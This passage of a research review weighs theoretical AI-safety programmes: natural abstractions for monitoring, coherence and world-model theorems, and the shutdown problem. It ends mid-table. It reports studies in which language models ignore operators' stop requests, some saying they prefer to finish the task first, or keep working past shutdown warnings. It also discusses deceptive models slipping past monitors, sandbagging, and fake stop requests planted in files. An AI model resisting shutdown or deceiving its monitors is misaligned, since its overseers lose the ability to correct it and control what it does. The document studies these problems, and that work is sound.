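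Mechanistic estimation is at stage 2 on the readiness scale, because its theorems and best results depend on random weights. The 2024 experiments used small trained models, but black-box methods did better than mechanistic ones. Mechanistic anomaly detection is at stage 1. In *returning to arc*, the centre's new executive director plans to spend six months finding mechanistic explanations of networks' behaviour and using them to detect misalignment. A reasonable first target would be to estimate the probability of a rare failure in a trained network, even a tiny one, better with a mechanistic method than with importance sampling.

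## Could natural abstractions show that a model's concepts match ours?

To get a warning before a model causes harm, a developer needs a definition of harm, and nobody can write one precise enough for a computer to check. This is why ARC has to assume a catastrophe detector. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about harm and may already have learned a good concept of it. If researchers could find that concept in the network's activations and show that it matches the human one, they could use it in a monitor or as a training target.

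The natural abstraction hypothesis, that different learners in the same world settle on largely the same concepts, gives some reason to expect this to work. John Wentworth, who has led this research, often uses the example of gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any error in an observer's knowledge of their motion. Soon nothing helps to predict the gas except its energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. Wentworth writes in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that this is as true for a superintelligence as for a human. The hope is that everyday concepts such as "tree", and perhaps "harm", are somewhat like energy, in that different learners would settle on them too.

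Wentworth and David Lorell have proved a theorem about when a concept in one learner must also be present in another. Nobody appears to have turned it into a procedure that runs on a large network.

### Do trained models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from images and another from text.

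To test this, researchers take about 1,000 images with captions. For each image, they find the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly to it. They do the same for its caption with a language model, then count how many of the ten captions belong to the ten images. Two unrelated models would match on about 1% by chance.

Part of the original evidence may have been a statistical artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can look more alike for two statistical reasons. Activations with many dimensions seem related even when they are not, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. Gröger and colleagues used shuffled data to estimate and correct for the similarity that arises by chance. The correlation between a language model's capability and its overall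 similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured similarity by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. This suggests that capable models increasingly agree on which things are alike, but not on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can remove the trend in overall similarity, so the broader claim remains open.

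*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models, including newer ones. With detailed captions written by people, models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test were more similar to a vision model (correlation 0.66). With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.46. Scores on mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with similarity, even when the captions were good. The best-matched vision and language models shared a little over three in ten neighbours, compared with about five in ten for two models trained on the same kind of data.

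This is decent evidence for a weak form of the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) goes further and calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". But two models that share three neighbours in ten could still represent any particular concept differently, and captioned photographs are a poor test of a concept like harm. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may be spurious, and that showing convergence requires a stronger criterion for what a representation is about. A developer who wants to rely on one concept in one network needs something closer to a guarantee.

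### Natural latents

A latent variable is a hidden quantity that a learner uses to explain what it observes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent by two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the data and Λ the latent variable. The first condition, mediation, is that the two parts are independent once Λ is given:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second, redundancy, is that either part is enough to work out Λ:

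H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Λ after seeing one part. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and splits the results into two sets of 500. For an observer who doesn't know the bias, the first set helps predict the second, since 400 heads in one suggests about 400 in the other. Once the observer learns the bias, the first set gives no further information about the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. Each set also gives a good estimate of the bias. For a coin that is close to fair, the typical error is √(0.25/500), or about 0.022. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent, provided it is needed only to the precision that 500 flips allow.

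The result depends on how the observer divides the data. A single coin flip gives very little information about the bias, so the bias is not redundant across individual flips. A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one requires the two parts of the data to share a quantity that each part fully determines, and to have nothing else in common.

### The translation theorem

Two learners can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal workings. Wentworth and Lorell asked when one learner can still be sure that its concept is also present in the other.

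Suppose a person and a network make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. The network's latent is then guaranteed to determine the person's if and only if the person's latent is natural.

The exact case has a short proof. Given the value of the network's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The person's concept can be worked out from either part, and both give the same answer. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so the network's latent must determine the concept.

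For the converse, the network could use all of X₁ as its latent, which trivially satisfies mediation. The person's concept must then be recoverable from X₁ alone. The network could also use X₂, so the concept must be recoverable from X₂ alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The guarantee is only that the network's latent contains the person's concept, and the latent may contain much else. If the network's latent is also natural, it and the person's concept determine each other, so the two concepts match.

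Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem has an error bound:

H(person's latent | network's latent) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

ε₁ is the error in mediation and ε₂ is the error in redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell work through a case in which someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the results of the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. Mediation holds exactly, so knowing the coin's bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but useful.

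The guarantee is less reassuring for safety, because entropy is an average over cases. A bound of 0.12 bits on a yes-or-no concept allows the network's latent to be uninformative in 12% of cases if it is perfect in the rest. The problem is worse for rare events. If a catastrophe occurs in 1 case in 100 million, the total uncertainty about whether one is occurring averages only about 0.0000003 bits, so a network could have no concept of the catastrophe and still satisfy any realistic bound. Researchers could choose data in which half the cases are catastrophic, but the guarantee would then apply only to that data and not to what the model encounters later.

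The assumption that both learners make the same predictions is also strong. They only have to agree about the two chosen parts of the data, and the network may be far better at predicting the rest of the world. But a developer most needs help where a model can predict a consequence that people can't, such as the toxicity of a new drug. In such cases the predictions differ, and the bound has no term for that difference.

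### From a theorem to a monitor

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains how the theorem could help someone who is studying a network's activations. For a concept such as harm, the procedure might have four steps:

1. Find two parts of the data for which the human concept is a natural latent.
2. Check that the network predicts those parts as people do.
3. Search the activations for directions that make the two parts independent. These must contain the human concept.
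4. Check that either part alone is enough to estimate the same directions. If it is, they match the human concept.

A developer could then build a monitor on those directions and have some idea of its reliability before using it. This would improve on an ordinary probe because identifying a concept by its structure would not, at least in principle, require labelled examples. The method could therefore help with cases that people can't label, such as a model's own deception.

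The first step is already difficult. Suppose the two parts are a nurse's notes on a patient and the patient's blood tests, and the concept is whether a drug harmed the patient. The notes and the tests both also depend on the patient's age and illness, so they remain correlated even when we know whether the drug did harm, and mediation fails. If the drug damaged the liver without causing symptoms, the notes would not show the harm, and redundancy would fail. Harm that a model concealed would break redundancy in the same way, because at least one account of events would show no sign of it.

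*Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that everyday concepts such as cars and trees are probably more complicated than single natural latents, with each concept built from several latents that are natural under different conditions. The plan is to work out these structures and extend the guarantee to them. Until someone does that for a concept like harm, a developer has nothing to search for in the third step.

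Another problem with the third step is that the theorem covers information but not how a network stores it. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but someone without the key can't read it. Similarly, a network's activations could contain enough information to tell whether an action is harmful, even if a monitor has no practical way to extract it.

### "Good" and "seems good"

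Even if a model's concept of harm matched ours perfectly, that would only show that the model understands harm. A misaligned model could use that concept to avoid being caught, so finding it would not rule out bad aims.

The method could also find the wrong concept. If "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is bad" probably is too. Training a model on human approval encourages it to represent how an action will look to the people judging it, and in most of its training data the actions that look good are good. A developer who mistook this representation for the concept "good" would build a monitor that fails to flag successful deception. Using it as a training target would be worse, because that would reward the model for deceiving people well.

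The theorem can separate the two concepts only if they differ somewhere in the chosen data. The developer therefore needs cases where something looks good but is not, and needs to know which cases those are. That brings back some of the labelling problem the method was supposed to avoid.

Researchers could study this on a small scale by training networks on a simulated boiler with a gauge that occasionally sticks, so that the true pressure and the reading usually agree. A second team would try to find the network's representation of the pressure using the two conditions, without labelled examples. If the team kept finding the gauge reading instead, the method would not be ready for finding a model's concept of "good".

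### Retargeting the search

Wentworth wants to use a matched concept to set a model's goal as well as to monitor the model. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he assumes that natural abstractions exist and that a capable model contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Researchers would find the search process and the concept they want the model to pursue, then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

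Retargeting the search would solve the inner alignment problem of making a model pursue the target its developers chose, but not the outer alignment problem of choosing a safe target. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's own concepts than "human values". He also expects that researchers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a misaligned model had time to develop. He does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

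The search process may not exist in a form that anyone can retarget. One critic points out that a model can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans if it can only perform 10¹⁵ operations. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and most of its skill would lie in coming up with good ones. If someone changed the goal it used to compare plans, it would still come up with plans suited to the old goal. Another critic cites Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules of thumb for winning. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still work but many of the rules would be useless.

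Wentworth replies that many rules of thumb depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the destination is a helpful guide wherever the destination is, and a program can derive it by ignoring the walls. He also notes that people take on new tasks all the time and work out how to do them.

That is a good argument for short tasks. Language models do the same when they follow a prompt, so developers can already set a model's immediate goal. Retargeting would add something only if it controlled what the model pursues across many situations, including when it reconsiders its goals. A commenter on the 2025 update doubts that this is possible even for a person. With enough neuroscience, someone might edit a brain to work on a maths problem for ten minutes, but making a person alone on an island work on it for much of the next 50 years would be far harder,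 because people keep asking why they are doing something. Those questions also help people solve hard problems, so whoever edited the brain couldn't simply remove the habit of asking them.

A defender replies that people can plan well for goals they don't hold, which suggests that planning and goals are fairly separate. Experiments could settle this disagreement about how capable models work inside, but nobody appears to have found and retargeted such a general search in a large language model.

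### How far has the program come?

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023. They thought the subject was important but the theory was much less complete than his writing suggested. His results did not cover how a network encodes its concepts. Some held only in the limit of infinite distance, whereas people use concepts at ordinary distances. The reviewers also found no major experiments, almost two years after Wentworth had announced a project to test the hypothesis.

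They also objected that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of its midpoint. If a physicist records their positions, either position is enough to tell which side both are on, so that information is redundant. If the physicist instead records their centre of mass and the distance between them, which is just as reasonable, the redundancy disappears.

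Wentworth agreed about encoding and infinite limits, and said he had been working on both. On the choice of variables, he replied that physical interactions are local, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. Jenner doubted that this rules out descriptions such as the centre of mass. Wentworth's argument is also weaker for a language model, because its data is text. Someone still has to choose how to divide the text into parts, even if two passages about the same event are an obvious choice.

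Wentworth said he had run some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He was still trying to find the right definitions, and thought it was hard to design a convincing test without them. This is a reasonable defence of an early theory, but it means the theory had not yet made a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong.

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea himself, was more critical. He spent many hours questioning Wentworth and concluded that the mathematics did not support the claims made for it. One theorem about shared information held only for an infinite number of variables. Soares objected that it could not apply to a concept like "window", because there are finitely many windows. He also thought that another result assumed the most important point, that a small summary of the data exists. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap.

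The 2025 theorem addresses the first of Soares's objections well, because it needs only two variables and has an explicit error bound. It does less to address the second. It shows what follows if a learner has a natural latent, but not that most useful concepts are natural latents or combinations of them. Soares expects that there are a great many natural abstractions and that a mind's design, training and goals determine which ones it uses. If so, a model's concepts could all be natural and still omit some of ours. Critics of the 2025 update similarly argue that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only to minds built like human ones.

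In that update, Wentworth describes natural latents as arguably the "only rigorous foothold" on the problem so far. He and Lorell spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on them, but in 2025 they shifted their main effort to finding the next step, which he calls "wide open". Part of the work is to start from the physical world and find which summaries it favours. The theory can help identify which information matters there, but not how best to represent it or what laws connect the resulting quantities.

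The other part is to start from trained networks and work out how patterns in the data end up inside them. A developer's procedure would depend on this part, which Wentworth says is the less understood of the two. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that the program has only one to ten full-time researchers.

Natural latents are at stage 2 on the readiness scale. The theorem is sound, but nobody has shown that a trained network and a person meet its assumptions for any concept that a safety decision depends on. Retargeting is at stage 1 because researchers have no agreed way to identify the search process in a network's weights. Studies of convergence use ordinary trained models, but they measure average similarity and would give a developer little reason to treat one model differently from another.

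## Does any theorem about agents apply to a particular network?

A model could share all our concepts and still do things we would hate. Agent foundations, the last of the five programs, is about what a system does with its knowledge. Most of its results are theorems about idealised agents, of the form "if a system has property P, then Q follows". The proofs are usually sound, but to use a theorem in a decision about a particular model, a developer has to find out whether that model has P.

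Nobody appears to have applied a theorem about agents to a frontier model in a way that affected a decision. Research on shutdown has come closest. Researchers trained two small language models until they had almost exactly the property that one theorem assumes, but the models only partly showed the behaviour that should have followed.

### Coherence theorems

An agent's preferences are complete if it can compare any two options, counting indifference as a comparison. They are transitive if, whenever it likes x at least as much as y and y at least as much as z, it likes x at least as much as z. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, set out the simplest coherence theorem. If an agent's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, there is a utility function u, which gives each option a score, such that

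x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y)

With further conditions on how the agent treats gambles, it also acts as if it maximised the average value of u.

The usual reason to expect capable systems to be coherent is the money pump. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can start with A, pay a pound to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back. Some alignment researchers have inferred that training will remove such cycles, and that a powerful AI will end up pursuing one utility function everywhere, which would be dangerous if the function were even slightly wrong. But training only removes mistakes that reduce a model's reward, and language models probably encounter few such trades.

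The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that researchers may be able to fit a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. A developer needs one that predicts what the model will do in new situations.

Studies disagree about how coherent language models are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models had fewer preference cycles and that a utility function described their choices more accurately. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if its chance of choosing the statement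 never fell as the statement improved.

| GPT-5.4 version | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, and the largest was not the most coherent. A model can fail the test by giving just one inconsistent answer in 20, but it passes if it rejects a statement every time, however good the statement gets.

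Wasson and colleagues had five models, with reasoning switched off, choose the worse of two moral violations. They tested each model on 12 sets of choices. In 60% of the sets, the choices fitted a ranking in which the model chose the higher-ranked violation at least half the time. Only 13% of the sets fitted when the model had to choose it at least nine times in ten. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to fit one.

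When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets, four of the five models seemed to have a coherent ranking. For at least three of them, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging can therefore make a model's answers look coherent when they aren't, which might explain some of the earlier results.

Even a model with coherent preferences may not act on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, which correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them. They then gave the models writing tasks and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman instead told the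 models to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

Writing quality is only one kind of behaviour, and Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did match their refusals and their advice on donations. But a developer who found an alarming utility function would have only weak evidence that the model would act on it. Completeness is hard to test in these experiments because most of them force the model to choose.

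### Measuring goal-directedness

A model with inconsistent preferences might still pursue a goal persistently, and some researchers try to measure this directly. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed scoring a system by how well the assumption that it is pursuing a particular goal predicts its actions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its relevant abilities toward a goal someone has given it. For example, a model that completes each of a job's three parts 90% of the time when it does them separately should finish the whole job about 73% of the time. If it finishes only half the time, a lack of ability at the parts doesn't explain the difference.

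Separating effort from skill could help a developer who suspects sandbagging. But both methods require a candidate goal, and researchers don't know a deceptive model's goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) disputes that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. These methods are at stage 1 as a way to find hidden goals, because researchers don't agree on what to compute.

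### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume only that an agent is competent, not that it is rational. They prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone can recover an accurate model of its environment from the choices it makes when given the right goals.

Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with an unknown probability P on each push. A researcher asks the robot to bet on whether the door will open at most 30 times in 100 pushes or more than 30 times, and the robot shows its choice by its first move. A competent robot picks the more likely option. The researcher then repeats the request with other numbers in place of 30. If the robot switches from one option to the other at around 40, P is about 0.4. Repeating this for every action in every situation gives a complete table of how the environment works, without anyone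 looking inside the robot.

The error in each probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 when n is 50 and 0.024 when n is 1,000.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. If an event's probability is 0.001, the bound at 1,000 steps is 0.0015, so the recovered table might give the event a probability of zero. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million, the bound is smaller than the probability itself only if the agent is competent at goals with about 220 million steps.

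Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure's average error was still low and shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. They also proved that an agent that is only good at achieving immediate results need not contain a world model.

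The theorem covers finite environments that the agent can fully observe, where the rules never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition rules out irreversible events, which include most of the harms developers worry about. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to less general agents. But nobody can calculate δ for a language model doing open-ended work, because that requires knowing how well the best possible agent would do.

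The result also has little bearing on whether a model is misaligned. An honest model and an equally capable deceptive one would both contain an accurate world model, so a developer who put the chance of misalignment at 2% would still put it at 2% after finding a world model. The procedure also works only if the model pursues the goals that researchers give it, which a sandbagging model might not do.

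One variant seems more promising. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is competent by the standards of its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. A developer could then compare a model's beliefs about the effects of its actions with its statements to users. This would be a useful check on honesty, but the theorem is at stage 2, and nobody appears to have tried the check on a language model.

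### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, works on a problem closer to the decisions that developers make. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems about why this is hard. Under certain conditions on an agent's preferences and planning:

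- An agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers what happens when it is pressed will try to cause it.
- An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer one or the other.
- The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button.

An example shows why indifference is rare. Suppose a research agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and it always prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent in at most six of them. In at least 30, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to influence when it stops.

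Other theorems estimate how common shutdown avoidance should be. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses results showing that, for most reward functions, the best strategy avoids states that an agent can never leave, and many mathematical models treat shutdown as such a state. These results apply to optimal agents, but Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), get closer to real training by considering every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour in training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting produces another function that fits the same behaviour but doesn't favour shutdown. If there are nine such states and the agent gives enough weight to future reward, at most a tenth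 of the functions favour shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar turn that into a probability for a trained agent by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of these functions. Thorstad (2026) rejects this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. If it were true, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing albino ones. Networks generalise from similar cases, though imperfectly, so the assumption as it stands is false for language models.

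Thorstad also objects that Thornley's theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. An urgent request to stop gives the agent evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent that cares about human wishes may also prefer complying with a request to defying it. Thorstad's dog, for example, wants to eat something disgusting in the street but drops it when told to. Such a preference violates one of the theorems' conditions, that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of interfering with the button and not about whether it interfered.

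Thornley worries that developers could not be confident they had trained such an aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences. That is a fair reply for future agents, but neither argument shows whether a particular model has the aversion, so that has to be tested.

### Training a model to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes avoiding the theorems by training agents to have incomplete preferences. Each agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so developers can test for this pattern. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

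He then argues in three steps:

1. An agent with no preference between runs of different lengths will also have none between gambles over runs of different lengths.
2. A competent agent won't pay to change the odds among outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone who is equally happy with every flavour of ice cream won't bribe the seller to rig a draw between them. So the agent won't pay to change how long it is likely to run.
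3. If resisting shutdown always costs the agent something, it won't resist.

The following example uses a badly misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| | If it stops early | If it stops late | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

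An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each stopping time, and it allows shutdown because doing so is better for both times. The proposal is attractive because it could work even if the developer has failed to give the agent good goals.

Agents with incomplete preferences can also be exploited by money pumps, so a critic might expect a capable agent to complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers think sticking to the plan would be irrational, but a developer only needs it to be possible.

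Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (2026). They gave two language models, each with about 8 billion weights, the same choice 32 times between a short run and a long one, and reduced the reward whenever a model repeated a length it had already chosen. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so the best strategy was to choose at random. The researchers then tested the models on new tasks, including some in which a model could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely.

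| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Chance of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |

Random choice would give 50% in the first row, so the models had learned the trained property almost perfectly. The theorem then predicts zero in the second row. The experiment doesn't show whether the lack of preference failed to extend to gambles or the models failed to meet one of the other conditions, which Thornley expects competent agents to meet without special training.

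The result is still encouraging. After training, accepting a lower score to delay shutdown was the most likely answer on fewer than 1% of the prompts, so a model that always gave its most likely answer would almost never choose it. But Llama became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so would improve its score for every stopping time, so it may have learned a cruder rule than neutrality. The tests were also multiple-choice questions about scores, and no model faced an actual shutdown.

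The property may make agents less useful. Thorstad describes a small grid in which an agent can collect more coins if it first extends its run. A neutral agent there chooses the longer run only half the time, however many extra coins it offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same time. Thornley argues that neutral agents would still be useful in realistic settings, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. Until they do, a developer can't tell how much usefulness would be lost in exchange for the extra safety.

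### Do current models stop when asked?

Thornley also helped develop a test that developers could use now. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop at ten points in recordings of coding work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from an authorised operator. Across the three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time.

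The researchers also removed the signature check, and separately planted fake requests in files that the models read during their work. These are some of the results for one set of tasks:

| Model | Ignored a request, with signature check | Ignored a request, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
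| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

The other columns suggest that Fable 5 was sensibly careful about who was giving the order, although a developer who saw only the 23% figure might conclude that it resists shutdown. This supports Thorstad's point that an agent's response depends on what it believes about the request. He also notes that three leading models kept working past a shutdown warning about 90% of the time in an earlier experiment, but that a clearer explanation of how to shut down eliminated similar behaviour in a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers.

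Uncertainty about who sent the request doesn't explain every failure. In recordings of real developers' work, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models' outputs included a stated preference for finishing the task first.

Biyani and colleagues found all of this without a theorem, but their test could show whether training for neutrality works outside multiple-choice questions. Researchers could train one copy of an open model with Cullen's method, leave another copy alone, and run both through the test. Qwen 3.8 27B would be a good choice because it ignores enough requests to leave room for improvement. The test should also include fake requests, because a model that stops for anyone would otherwise look better than it is.

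### Guarantees of corrigibility

Accepting shutdown is one part of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to be corrected. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible agent as one that tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their control as it develops.

One standard model is the off-switch game, in which an AI can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide. Suppose the AI thinks its planned action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting has an expected value of −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human can tell whether the action is good and allows it only if it is, letting the human decide has an expected value of 6. An AI that aims to satisfy people's preferences but is unsure what they are therefore has a reason to defer.

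That reason is less reliable when neither the human nor the AI sees the whole situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less. Better monitoring might therefore make the AI defer less. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a similar game, in which the human sends an instruction and the AI may block it, obey it or shut itself down. *Human Control* (2023) counts a shutdown problem as solved if the human's average payoff is at least zero.

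The off-switch result depends on the AI wanting to satisfy people and knowing that it might be wrong about how. Nobody can verify that a language model meets these conditions. Verifying them would be nearly as hard as showing that the model is aligned, and a developer who could show that would have much less need for the theorem.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design that keeps obedience and limits on the agent's impact separate from its task, so that they take priority when they conflict with the task. Nayebi proves that if the agent learns each value with a small enough average error and plans almost optimally, there is an upper limit on the probability that it violates a safety property.

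This is an improvement on theorems that require perfect agents, because a developer could measure the errors and calculate the limit they imply. But today's developers usually combine many considerations in a single reward, so their models have no separate safety values to measure. The guarantee could only apply to a model built with separate safety values. Even then, an average error measured on test inputs would be little evidence of how the model responds to a rare trigger missing from those inputs.

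Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Corrigibility can still be certified over a limited number of steps, so a developer that suspects tampering could hope for a guarantee about a particular job, but not for a method that covers every modified agent forever.

### Ruling out a design

Thornley calls his approach "constructive decision theory", and it suggests the best defence of agent foundations, which is that the theorems may be most useful for choosing what to build, what to rule out and what to test. Thornley's theorems are a reason not to expect an agent with complete preferences to be indifferent to shutdown. The world-model theorem is a reason not to rely on keeping an agent ignorant of its environment if it also has to be good at long tasks. Neutrality is a specific property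 developers can train for, and they probably would not have thought of it without the mathematics.

These arguments only help if developers might otherwise have built the designs that the theorems rule out. Frontier developers don't write down a utility function and build an agent to maximise it. The networks they train can rank moral violations differently when someone swaps the order of the options. A theorem about perfectly coherent agents doesn't directly apply to such a network, even a nearly coherent one, unless the theorem includes an error bound. Richens and Nayebi's work is therefore a better guide to what the field should produce than the classic coherence theorems.

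Most of the theorems are at stage 2. Training for neutrality is at stage 3 because Cullen and colleagues tested it on small language models. Outside groups have reached stage 4 by measuring frontier models' preferences and responses to shutdown requests. But these are black-box tests, and no theorem yet lets us reliably predict from their results what a model will do in other situations.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this field began, put policy and public communication ahead of research in January 2024. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before developers built the systems the research was meant for, though it hadn't found the mathematics to be wrong.

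## Can the programs deliver before the decisions fall due?

AI developers have sped up since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put policy ahead of research. Anthropic gave selected customers Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Its top model has changed every two or three months. Decisions about internal use come even sooner. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview more than a month before any customer did.

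Theory develops more slowly. Timaeus began applying singular learning theory to safety in October 2023, and researchers from that program first used it on a practical fault, reward models' bias toward long answers, in September 2026. But a method finished too late for one model can be ready for the next, because only the measurement, not the research behind it, has to fit between two releases.

### What fits in a waiting period

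Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation to slow the cycle down, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the main proposal, under which a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

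Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve.

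Fourteen days is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic allowed for its first review of Mythos Preview. A wait also makes slow tests cheaper. If a developer has to keep a model out of its research for 60 days anyway, a test that takes 50 days causes no further delay to that use. Some of the programs' measurements would fit easily, and others would not fit in a wait of any length:

| Measurement | Time or computation | What the tester needs |
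|---|---|---|
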